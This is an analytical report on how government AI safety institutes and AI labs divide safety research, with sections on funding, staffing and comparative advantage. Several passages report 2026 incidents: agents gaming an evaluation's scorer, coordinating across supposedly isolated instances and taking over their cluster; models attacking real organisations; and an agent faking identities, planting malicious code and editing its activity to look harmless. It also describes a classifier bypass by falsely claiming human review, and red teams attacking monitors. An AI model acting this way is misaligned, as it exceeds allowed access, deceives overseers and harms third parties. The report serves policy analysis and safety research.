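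Song and colleagues also propose *areas of mutual interest*, meaning research that rivals would want to share. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but exchange safety information, because a crash can harm the whole industry. AI companies and countries might likewise share work that would give a competitor little advantage, such as risk evaluations, risk management standards, verification methods, and definitions of the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous.

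The argument is weaker for research that also improves a product. A company that finds a better way to get agents to follow instructions might prefer to keep it secret, even if sharing it would make everyone's agents safer. Cooperation may therefore be easiest in assessment, where governments already do much of their work, and hardest in development work that helps companies sell models. This is only a tendency, since Anthropic has published the code for one of its interpretability methods.

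Agreement on a list is also limited evidence of convergence, because the planning committee built its draft from existing agendas, including those of UK AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If one organisation works only on weapons tests and another only on interpretability, both may be happy with a list that includes both topics, and neither has to change what it does. The agreement does show that people from competing labs and countries accepted one another's topics as part of the same field, and it gave them a shared vocabulary for dividing up the work.

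A list of topics also doesn't show how much effort each should get. Assessment has seven of the 13 subheadings (54%) on the Singapore document's contents page, while development and control have three each. But development takes up about 11 of the 24 pages (46%), and assessment only 6 (25%). Either measure could be used to support a claim about the participants' priorities, but neither shows how they would divide a budget.

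### AI agents that attacked real systems

In 2026 both governments and labs had to deal with AI agents that attacked real organisations during tests. The most serious case began in July, when OpenAI ran an internal evaluation of the cyber abilities of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased model. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI said that agents exploited weaknesses in the test environment and retrieved the benchmark's answers from Hugging Face. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answers.

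Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was head of safety at the US centre from 2024 to 2026, sees the attack as a warning about loss of control. In lectures he published with Wiblin, he argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The agents even took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. The main differences were that they did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or aim to take complete control.

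These are large omissions, and one could argue that the attack mostly showed that OpenAI's test environment was insecure. OpenAI had also given the models more freedom than they would normally have. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable said in TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) that calling such agents "rogue" was "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". The disagreement affects research priorities because fixing a security failure requires better isolation, while fixing an alignment failure requires changing the model. The attack gave reasons to do both, since better isolation would have stopped the agents but not made them less inclined to try.

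Other companies found similar problems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The testing company Irregular had provided and misconfigured the test environments. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, so treating the targets as part of the exercise was reasonable at first.

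Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how three models responded to mounting evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 worked out that it was on the live internet and would be attacking a real target, but later convinced itself that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though Anthropic thought that even this model had gone too far. The models behaved differently after the same security failure, which is a reason to study alignment as well as to fix the test environment.

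UK AISI's own incident took place between 25 and 28 July. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, so they did not have to escape. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* (2026) reports that 10 of 122 runs went wrong. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

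In the worst run, which lasted 34.5 hours, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities, one of which claimed to have checked the code independently. When somebody questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer spotted and rejected the malicious code. Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

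UK AISI's rate of 8% cannot be compared with Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, because most of Anthropic's runs presumably took place in a sealed environment, where a model willing to attack a real target could not do so. In UK AISI's test, every agent could. Its rate is therefore a better guide than Anthropic's to what such models might do with open internet access and weak filters, though it is less informative about ordinary use.

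### What each side changed

UK AISI first responded with engineering measures. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) reports that it introduced stricter network controls and purpose-built monitoring to catch unsanctioned actions earlier. However, an agent in a closed network may perform worse than one that can search the internet as a real attacker would.

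The institute's research also changed. In September it published a new evaluation of how often models carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, a failure it had come across by accident, and ran the tests in simulations instead of on the live internet. In October it examined why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, much as a lab's alignment team would.

The government's measures went beyond research. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on responding to incidents involving AI agents and on identifying and reporting near misses. It also said the government would consider strengthening a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. The October Budget followed with a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, whose investigations could give alignment researchers useful evidence.

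By the end of November, human control of AI was a priority for Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The UK AI Security Institute had warned him in a letter that no reliable evidence showed that existing methods could control substantially more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

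Burnham wants other countries to agree on four "guardrails" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The first, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is close to a plain-language description of alignment, interpretability and control, but it is a diplomatic aim, with no figure for how much research Britain will fund.

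The labs mostly responded with security and safety documentation. Anthropic paused the evaluations concerned while it added safeguards. In September, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning runs could continue, and by November it had introduced safety cases, a form of argument that UK AISI had spent two years promoting and developing for AI. The institute does not deserve all the credit, because the idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Google DeepMind had also included safety cases in its 2025 plan.

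The US government's response has been narrower. President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advancing AI. Its work includes cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that the voluntary White House accord calls for companies to monitor their models' alignment. This leaves the work to the companies rather than the US centre, whose remit still focuses on capabilities, security and foreign competition.

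### How far each country converged with the labs

The research topics of the UK government and the labs have converged, though they were never far apart. Both had named loss of control and misuse as risks by 2024, and the main change was that the UK started to look for solutions. The incidents then made loss of control a concern for the prime minister as well as the institute.

Government and lab methods have partly converged. UK AISI now tests labs' internal monitors, studies models' internal activity and investigates the causes of misaligned behaviour, while labs use safety cases and rely more on outside tests. The largest remaining difference is that only a lab can change how it trains its best model and observe the effects.

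It is harder to tell whether effort has converged, but extending the earlier count of the UK institute's 2026 blog posts back to 2024 gives a rough indication.

| Year | Research posts | Mainly about misaligned behaviour or loss of control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 2025 | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| 2026, to late October | 31 | 10 | 32% |

Most of the increase came in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents cannot have caused it. The numbers are so small that moving a single post in 2024 would double that year's share. The 2026 Budget also put far more new money into biosecurity and cyber defence than into rogue agents. Without a similar series for the labs, it is impossible to tell whether the gap between government and lab priorities narrowed, stayed the same or widened.

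In the US, convergence has been one-sided. Labs now test for the cyber, biological and chemical risks that the centre studies, but the centre has not added alignment or interpretability to its remit. It employed Christiano, who was deeply worried about AI takeover, without making takeover an official priority.

The US government's methods have moved somewhat closer to the labs', because the centre and the developers test the same models and can do joint research. There is no useful evidence on whether the two sides now divide their effort more similarly, since the centre has not said how it divides its evaluations between types of risk.

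The centre might not need a new remit to study loss of control. Its current remit is to focus on "demonstrable risks", and loss of control seems to qualify even though it is not among the listed examples. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations without anyone telling them to. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar.

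## Comparative advantage as an explanation

The US centre may do more good by testing AI models for weapons and cyberattack risks and leaving alignment to the labs, even if its remit allows it to study loss of control. On this view, the difference in priorities is a sensible division of labour. Economists use the same reasoning to explain why a country that makes everything more efficiently than its neighbour can still gain from trading with it.

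Applied to AI safety research, the argument has four premises:

- Governments and labs face different *opportunity costs*. The opportunity cost of an evaluation is the other research that the same people could have done in that time.
- Both sides know roughly what these costs are.
- Each side does more of the work for which its opportunity cost is lower.
- Each side can use the other's results.

### A worked example

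Suppose a lab team can produce 10 alignment results or 5 evaluations in a year, and a government team can produce 2 alignment results or 4 evaluations. The lab team is better at both, but it gives up two alignment results for each evaluation it produces, while the government team gives up only half of one.

| Arrangement | Lab team | State team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both split their time equally | 5 alignment results, 2.5 evaluations | 1 alignment result, 2 evaluations | 6 alignment results, 4.5 evaluations |
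| State only evaluates, lab spends a tenth of its time on evaluation | 9 alignment results, 0.5 evaluations | 4 evaluations | 9 alignment results, 4.5 evaluations |

Specialising produces three more alignment results and just as many evaluations, although nobody works harder or gets better at anything.

Both sides benefit only if they share what they produce. If the state gives the lab 2 evaluations in return for 2 alignment results, the lab ends up with 7 alignment results and 2.5 evaluations, and the state with 2 of each. Each side then has as many evaluations as it had when it split its time, and more alignment results. If they share nothing, the state has no alignment results. Sharing research should be easier than trading most goods, since a lab that publishes a result can still use it.

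The numbers are invented, and there is no standard unit for an "alignment result", but the conclusion depends only on the ratios. The state should lean towards evaluation as long as it gives up less alignment research per evaluation than the lab does.

### Why the costs differ

Labs have the weights, the training data and most of the computing power that experiments on frontier models require. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced the company's grant to the Alignment Project in February 2026, describes labs as uniquely placed to do alignment research that depends on these resources. The exercise in finding a model's hidden objective supports this, because the team without training data failed.

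Governments know things about weapons and attackers that labs do not. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, on a classifier to detect nuclear misuse in conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* credits the "complementary strengths of industry and government". Much information about nuclear weapons is secret, so a company working alone could not be sure which answers were dangerous, and NNSA has no chatbot of its own to monitor.

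Governments also have legal authority, but so far it has done little to make evaluation easier for them. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where US government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. A regulator can buy a car, but an institute that wants to test an unreleased AI model usually needs the developer's permission. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, which announced the UK institute, Sunak (2023) treated this permission as an asset, saying that the companies had trusted Britain with privileged access.

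The other advantage of governments is that they do not sell the models they test, so they have less reason to prefer a reassuring result. Sunak did not want to rely on AI developers "marking their own homework". He pointed out that they were the only people testing AI for safety and were competing to build the best models fastest.

An outside evaluator's independence can be valuable even if the lab's testers are more skilled. Suppose the public gives a lab's evaluation of its own model half the weight of an outsider's. The lab's 5 evaluations are then worth 2.5 outside evaluations, and the lab must give up four alignment results instead of two to produce evidence worth one outside evaluation.

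But a government with no AI product to sell is not necessarily neutral. In its agenda, the AI Security Institute describes AI as central to the UK's plan for economic growth. In the US, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the testing centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. According to ABC News, some critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

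A government can also get outside help with its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right roughly half the time and usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. Scale's head of policy argues that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. If he is right, part of the government's contribution is its ability to keep a test out of developers' hands, and a contractor can write the questions.

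### What the two sides say about the division

One of UK AISI's criteria for choosing research is whether a solution is "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". This is close to comparative advantage but not the same. In the worked example, the lab is better at both kinds of work, so a state team that asked what it could do better than anyone else would find nothing. It would have to ask instead what it gives up by doing each kind. The two questions have the same answer only where the government is better in absolute terms, as it probably is at independent testing with secret information.

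In announcing its grant, OpenAI says that "labs do not retain a comparative advantage" in many kinds of useful inquiry, and that it wants independent teams to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. It considers UK AISI well placed to direct the money because the institute has run research funds, has a coalition of backers, and has a large pool of proposals that experts have already reviewed. OpenAI gives no evidence on relative costs, and a company announcing a donation has reason to praise the recipient. Still, OpenAI was willing to say that outsiders should do some alignment research and to fund that work.

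Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming UK AISI's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help developers coordinate. He thought most people at labs meant well, but that market forces pushed them to put speed before caution. He also worried that safety research inside a lab can speed up AI development, a drawback that the worked example leaves out.

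After leaving UK AISI, Irving told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that the institute had put him close to national security agencies and policymakers and given him a hearing with other governments, which a lab could not have done. He said UK AISI could present its own research together with work by nonprofits such as METR and Apollo, and foreign officials took more notice than if the nonprofits had approached them directly.

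Irving also thinks that many safety researchers at labs should move to governments, because labs already have so many that one more adds relatively little. He accepts that it would probably be bad if they all left. His argument is about the value of adding one researcher, while the worked example uses a team's average output. A lab may be five times as productive at alignment on average, yet gain less from its hundredth alignment researcher than a government would from its tenth. Diminishing returns therefore favour labs and governments each doing some of both kinds of work.

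### Why one evaluation cannot replace another

The example's total of 4.5 evaluations treats the lab's and the state's as interchangeable. In practice, a lab needs its own tests during development, when a model keeps changing and faults are easiest to fix. Suppose the lab has to do 2.5 internal evaluations whatever the state does, which leaves it time for only 5 alignment results. If the state team tests full-time, the totals are 5 alignment results and 6.5 evaluations, compared with 6 and 4.5 if it splits its time. Two more independent evaluations may well be worth losing one alignment result, but this gain is much smaller than before, when alignment results could rise from 6 to 9 only because the lab almost stopped evaluating.

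Labs have not moved away from evaluation as government institutes have grown, although the simple version of the comparative advantage argument implies that they should have. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the work of UK AISI, the US centre and METR as "additional testing and evaluation", alongside risk research and testing by the company's own teams. Strauss and colleagues counted corporate papers and also found that companies concentrated on testing as well as alignment.

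A disagreement about Claude Mythos 5 shows why outsiders cannot rely on a lab's tests alone. Anthropic and UK AISI both found it the most aggressive model they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

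The difference matters when interpreting Anthropic's later results. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the company found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. If the newer model is also better at recognising a simulation, some of this improvement may disappear in real use. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI could not check the result before the model's release because Anthropic had not given it access.

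### When labs and governments share their work

Earlier cooperation had gone well. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave government testers prototypes of its Constitutional Classifiers, access to its models with and without safeguards, and details of known weaknesses. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked and so tell whether a change to an attack had helped. The teams were in daily contact at critical times.

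The testers got past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the request. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of fixing the one flaw. Each side got something it could not easily have produced alone. Anthropic got skilled attackers who knew how national security threats work, and the governments learned how well a leading model's defences held up. AISI similarly describes the purpose of such work as informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers improve their security.

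In September 2026 this cooperation broke down for a time. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says the institute had never before been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic did not explain the decision. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, so not every developer had stopped cooperating.

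Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The institute had resumed testing by mid-October.

A lab that withholds a model also withholds what the state needs to produce an evaluation. Trade in ordinary goods rarely depends on one side in this way. A country that stops selling steel to its neighbour, for example, does not usually stop the neighbour from growing wheat. Another government can also interrupt the exchange between a lab and the institute, even if both want it to continue.

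However, an interruption of a few weeks would not be a good reason for the institute to give up testing. In the worked example, the state team would have to lose more than three-quarters of its evaluation output before it had to forgo more alignment research per evaluation than the lab. A permanent loss of access to the leading models might be a good enough reason.

Governments can withhold results too. ABC News reports that the US centre has stopped publishing its research. The centre may still send its findings to developers, but universities, nonprofits and other governments cannot build on findings it does not publish or share with them.

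### Why governments would leave theory alone

Much alignment theory requires little access to models, so the labs' main advantage hardly applies to it. Suppose that the two teams can also produce theoretical results, and that the 10 and 2 alignment results in the earlier example were all experimental.

| Kind of work | Lab team's yearly output | State team's yearly output | State output relative to lab |
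|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Theoretical results | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Alignment experiments | 10 | 2 | 20% |

When there are more than two kinds of work, economists rank them by the state's output relative to the lab's. The state should work down from the top of the list, and the lab should work up from the bottom. Where they meet depends on how much of each kind of work people want. With these invented numbers, theory is nearly as good a use of the state's time as evaluation, and much better than experiments. Comparative advantage could therefore explain why a government did not retrain frontier models, but not why it ignored alignment theory.

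The case for governments doing theory is stronger if labs neglect it. Irving says that labs do hardly any, for "cultural and historical reasons". Decades of machine learning have taught their researchers that experiments work, and he thinks this may stop being true once AI exceeds human ability. He adds that labs now say they want to do more theory but have not started. If he is right, habit partly explains the labs' priorities. But Irving has an interest in saying that labs neglect theory, since it is one of the main ways Resolution, the nonprofit he co-founded, intends to differ from them.

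Universities may be better at theory than either labs or governments, since they already employ mathematicians and economists. A government could specialise in choosing and funding their research. UK AISI did this with the Alignment Project's first 60 grants, and its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Comparative advantage fits this arrangement well, but it does not explain why other governments have mostly supported much less theory, since they could also have paid academics to do it.

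### Whether anyone chose this division

In ordinary trade, labour can be divided efficiently without anyone planning it or knowing everyone's costs, because prices steer people towards the work they do relatively cheaply. Governments and labs do not buy research from each other at market prices, so an efficient division of research between them would probably require a deliberate choice.

The British government chose evaluation. Sunak wanted to find out what new models could do, and argued that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. He did not say that labs should therefore handle alignment, and he mentioned the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI completely.

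The next stage was much less planned. When Irving joined UK AISI in April 2024, most of its technical work consisted of evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards. While considering the job, he had asked what he would work on if others already had evaluations covered. Somebody replied, "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He went on to spend most of his time on safety cases for loss of control. The institute's work broadened partly because a researcher with particular interests arrived, and apparently not because officials had compared opportunity costs.

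Irving's departure had little to do with comparative advantage either. He told 80,000 Hours that he left because it was better for his partner to be back in the US. His move took an important part of the British government's expertise in alignment theory to an American nonprofit.

Researchers' career choices may still help direct them to where they are relatively most useful, as prices do in a market. Irving moved to government because he thought he could have more impact there, and all but one of the people he consulted agreed. If enough researchers reason this way, this sorting will tend to happen without anyone planning it. But pay and location also affect where researchers go, and governments can hire them only for work that ministers are willing to fund.

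### Differences between countries and over time

If comparative advantage shapes priorities, governments should differ from one another as well as from labs. The US has most of the leading labs within its jurisdiction and can test their models against its own nuclear secrets. Britain's access to these models depends on American companies and, as September showed, on American officials. We would therefore expect the US to concentrate on national security testing and Britain to do relatively more work that needs no access, including theory, and this is roughly what they do. But Britain also runs some of the most demanding cyber tests, which suggests that an institute's size and skill matter as well as its country's natural advantages.

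Smaller countries have even more reason to specialise. Irving advises other governments' institutes to do some research of their own, so that they have the technical skill to judge other people's. But he advises them not to try to evaluate every risk, which UK AISI comes close to doing. He would rather they pooled evidence from all the institutes and nonprofits before presenting it to policymakers.

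Priorities should also change as costs do. Anthropic's automated researchers, which worked on small open models, could make alignment experiments much cheaper for governments. If such tools doubled the alignment output of both teams in the worked example, the state would still have a comparative advantage in evaluation, because the ratio between the two teams' costs would stay the same. If they helped only the state, it would have reason to switch only if its alignment output more than quadrupled. But labs have better models and more computing power to run automated researchers, so their lead in experiments could just as easily grow.

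## Limited technical capacity as an explanation

Governments may choose evaluation because they lack the means to do alignment research, however important officials think it is. This explanation is simpler than comparative advantage, which does not explain why most governments do so little alignment theory, since that work requires hardly any access to models.

*Technical capacity* is an institution's ability to do research of a particular kind. Suppose a government institute wants to find out whether a new training method makes models less deceptive. It needs:

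- *staff* who can design the experiment and recognise a misleading result
- *pay* high enough to attract those people
- *computing power* to retrain a model many times
- *access* to a model similar enough to the best ones for the result to matter
- *retention*, so that the same people are still there two years later to follow up the result

An institute can have plenty of one kind of technical capacity and little of another. With a larger budget it could buy more computers, but the money would not oblige a lab to hand over a model.

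### What the institutes can spend

The US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* adds that the centre received the same amount in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, while the models it tests became far more capable.

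A September 2026 column in Mint gives UK AISI's annual budget as about £66 million, though that number may describe an earlier year. The British technology department's plan gives the institute £60 million a year, or about $80 million, which fits the one-eighth figure. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's and its funding at almost six times, though the funding ratio looks too low at current exchange rates.

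| Budget | Per year | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | $10 million |
| US centre under a House bill | $20 million | $20 million |
| What the bill's sponsor thinks the centre needs | About $100 million | About $100 million |
| UK AISI, as planned before October 2026 | £60 million | $80 million |
| UK AISI, if its extra £120 million covers four years | £90 million | $121 million |

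The House science committee unanimously approved the bill in June 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the amount to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Funding for fiscal 2027 was also delayed. *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill for the centre's parent department, was still a working draft on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

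The US centre has to spread its budget across many tasks. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the White House's AI plan of July 2025 gave it seventeen, from security research to tracking foreign AI. If the centre split its budget equally, each task would get less than $600,000 a year.

### What the institutes can pay

UK AISI uses a "technical allowance" to pay more than normal civil service salaries. Its September 2026 job advertisement, *Control Red Team*, gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance adds £70,395, almost half the total. The institute also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension.

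Ten researchers at the top level would therefore cost about £1.7 million a year, before computing and office costs. That is less than 3% of UK AISI's £60 million budget, so it can easily afford a small alignment team. The same team would take up 22% of the US centre's budget. Lack of money is a much better explanation for the US centre's priorities than for UK AISI's.

The top pay of £145,000 is about $195,000. Labs can also offer shares in companies whose value has risen enormously. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July that it was hard to recruit people who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the US centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty", or temporary spells in government. NIST also offers guest researcher posts and collaborates with nonprofits, which lets the centre use some experts without matching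 their salaries.

Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that the institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers. This shortage of senior researchers may hold back alignment research more than total headcount does. A junior researcher can run a well-designed experiment, but a new research programme needs someone who can tell which problems are worth years of work.

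### Computing power and access to models

UK AISI has more technical capacity than most universities because it has public supercomputers and early access to models. Its Control Red Team trains models for its own experiments and studies the monitors that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to catch misbehaving agents. The institute also does not need a frontier lab's resources to do useful alignment research. Anthropic's automated researchers, for instance, tested each idea by training a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU.

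Irving used to think that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a lab, a view he calls "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*. Some work is easiest to do at a company, such as full-scale reinforcement learning or research that needs complete access to the internals of the most capable models. But he thinks people at labs easily come to see this work as the important part of the field, and that groupthink has helped narrow the range of approaches they try.

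If he is right, governments lack the capacity for one kind of alignment research but not for alignment research in general. The British government tested this by building a team.

### How UK AISI built an alignment team and lost its leader

Irving agreed to join UK AISI in December 2023, started in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. By mid-2025 the institute was advertising jobs on a new team whose research he led. The team's agenda and the outside projects it funded show that a government could do this work.

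In May 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving, for family reasons, to start a nonprofit. He called UK AISI his favourite job so far, said much of the friction of working in government had eased, and stayed on as an adviser. When he joined, he had found the institute less bureaucratic than DeepMind. None of this suggests that he left because the institute could not support his research.

The nonprofit launched in June as Sequent and later became Resolution. Two other members of UK AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, were among the founders. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks develop during training. More researchers from both groups joined, though Resolution did not say how many came from the government. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many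 in Berkeley and some working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

In July, Resolution announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, which confirmed it only six weeks after the first conversation.

The British government announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI in October, five months after Irving said he was leaving. Hürriyet Daily News puts this at $161 million, almost exactly the maximum value of Resolution's grant. But UK AISI has to cover cyberattacks, biology, crime and much else, so even an equal split between its strands of work would give alignment and control only about $29 million of the new money. Resolution can spend its whole grant on alignment and related costs.

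### What Resolution's founders say about scale

Resolution's founders want a large organisation partly so that specialists in different areas can work together closely, since a partial success in one area may fill a gap in another. For example, game theory might show that a debate method would be safe if both models played it perfectly, but learning theory is needed to show whether training can produce such play. Colleagues who meet weekly would share ideas about 150 times in three years, compared with six times for groups in separate organisations that share ideas every six months.

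They also want to automate much of the research. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof, which gives an AI system a clear signal of success. People would still have to choose which theorems are worth proving. The founders think most of the expected benefit comes from automating a great deal of research, which means paying for a very large number of tokens. They originally hoped to raise $100–150 million and planned to raise at least ten times as much if the approach worked.

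A large organisation can also spread the cost of security across many projects, and labs may refuse to share their best models with a group that cannot protect them. UK AISI already had security arrangements and early access to models, so in this respect the researchers left it for an institution that started with less capacity.

If the founders are right about automation, governments may soon find it harder to keep up. Ten times Resolution's original target would be at least $1 billion, while UK AISI has about $480 million over four years, including the October increase. But the founders are not confident that automation will work in time. They warn that some mistakes by AI researchers will be very hard to catch, and that a proof about a simplified model leaves room for doubt about a real one.

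The founders' case for independence concerns labs. They considered joining one, but thought it would be easier from outside to raise the alarm and to avoid being drawn into the same few lines of research as everyone else. They did not say that government was too slow, too poor or too bureaucratic for their plans. Irving contrasts the team's work at UK AISI, which bet on building up the field by supporting outside researchers, with Resolution's heavier bet on automation, but he does not say whether UK AISI could have made that heavier bet too.

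### Who still works on alignment at UK AISI

UK AISI has continued to work on alignment. Its alignment team was still hiring in October, and other groups at the institute study related problems. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, another job advertisement, sought people for the Model Transparency team, with a deadline in June. *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* offered research placements with another group at the institute through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

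The remaining work seems to be more testing than theory. According to the AI Security Institute's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the Alignment Red Team looks for misalignment in frontier models and tries to find its causes. The Control Red Team attacks companies' monitors. Both are part of a Red Team of about a dozen people that has spent two years trying to break developers' safeguards against misuse and misalignment.

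UK AISI's shift towards testing does not necessarily mean that it could keep its testers but not its theorists. The Alignment Red Team was recruiting in March, before Irving's announcement, so the institute did not create it to replace the people who left. Irving also describes a change at the labs that would have encouraged more testing anyway. When UK AISI began to study control, no developer had deployed any control measures, so researchers had to invent defences before they could attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that testers can attack.

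Retention is still a problem for a small team that depends on one senior researcher. If each senior researcher has a 25% chance of leaving in any year, a team with one has a 32% chance of still having that person after four years, while a team with three has a 68% chance of still having at least one of them. This calculation assumes that people decide independently. If colleagues follow one another to a new organisation, as happened here, the larger team's chance is much lower than 68%.

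Resolution may make it harder for governments to hire experienced researchers. Its founders accept that these researchers are scarce and that hiring them could add to the shortage. They don't plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring, so they will compete for the staff that UK AISI has most trouble finding. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it won't match the value of shares in a frontier lab.

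The institute's management has changed too. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott and became interim director in September 2025, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, took over in August 2026, according to UKTN (2026). The institute continued testing while it had three directors in about a year, so high turnover at the top does not necessarily stop research.

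### An alignment researcher at the US centre

The US centre has never had an alignment programme like UK AISI's, but its head of safety from 2024 to 2026 was Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to Christiano and Wiblin.

Christiano still advises the centre, but his main job is now at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on a theoretical approach to alignment in case current methods fail completely. He also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that oversees safety and security at OpenAI.

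Alignment did not become an official priority at the US centre while Christiano was there, which suggests that the centre lacked more than alignment expertise. He was only one researcher, and the centre had little money to build a team around him. Still, his time there shows that an expert's interests do not automatically become a government's priorities. At UK AISI, Irving's managers let him move from safety cases to alignment, and he had a budget to hire other people.

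The US centre has had even less stable leadership than UK AISI. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and by November the head of NIST was also acting as the centre's director. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked, so better pay would not have prevented it.

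Irving and Christiano both went to nonprofits that work on theory, and both still advise their former employers. Governments can therefore keep some of the two researchers' expertise, at least for a while. An adviser can warn officials that a proposed safety argument is weak, but cannot train staff or run a research programme the way a full-time chief scientist can.

### Whether a shortage explains the choice of evaluation

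A shortage of experts can explain why a government does little research, but not why it chooses one subject over another. Evaluation also needs people who are hard to find. The US centre has sought AI engineers, cyber specialists, biosecurity experts, structural biologists and researchers who know how to validate measurements. Kratsios has described the difficulty of recruiting experts to test and evaluate models.

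The hardest evaluation problems can take much the same judgement as alignment research. UK AISI's Control Red Team wants to estimate how often a monitor would catch dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Suppose the monitor catches 95 of 100 attacks that the team has devised. It might still miss every attack of a kind the team did not think of, so the team has to work out what the 95% success rate shows about a real agent.

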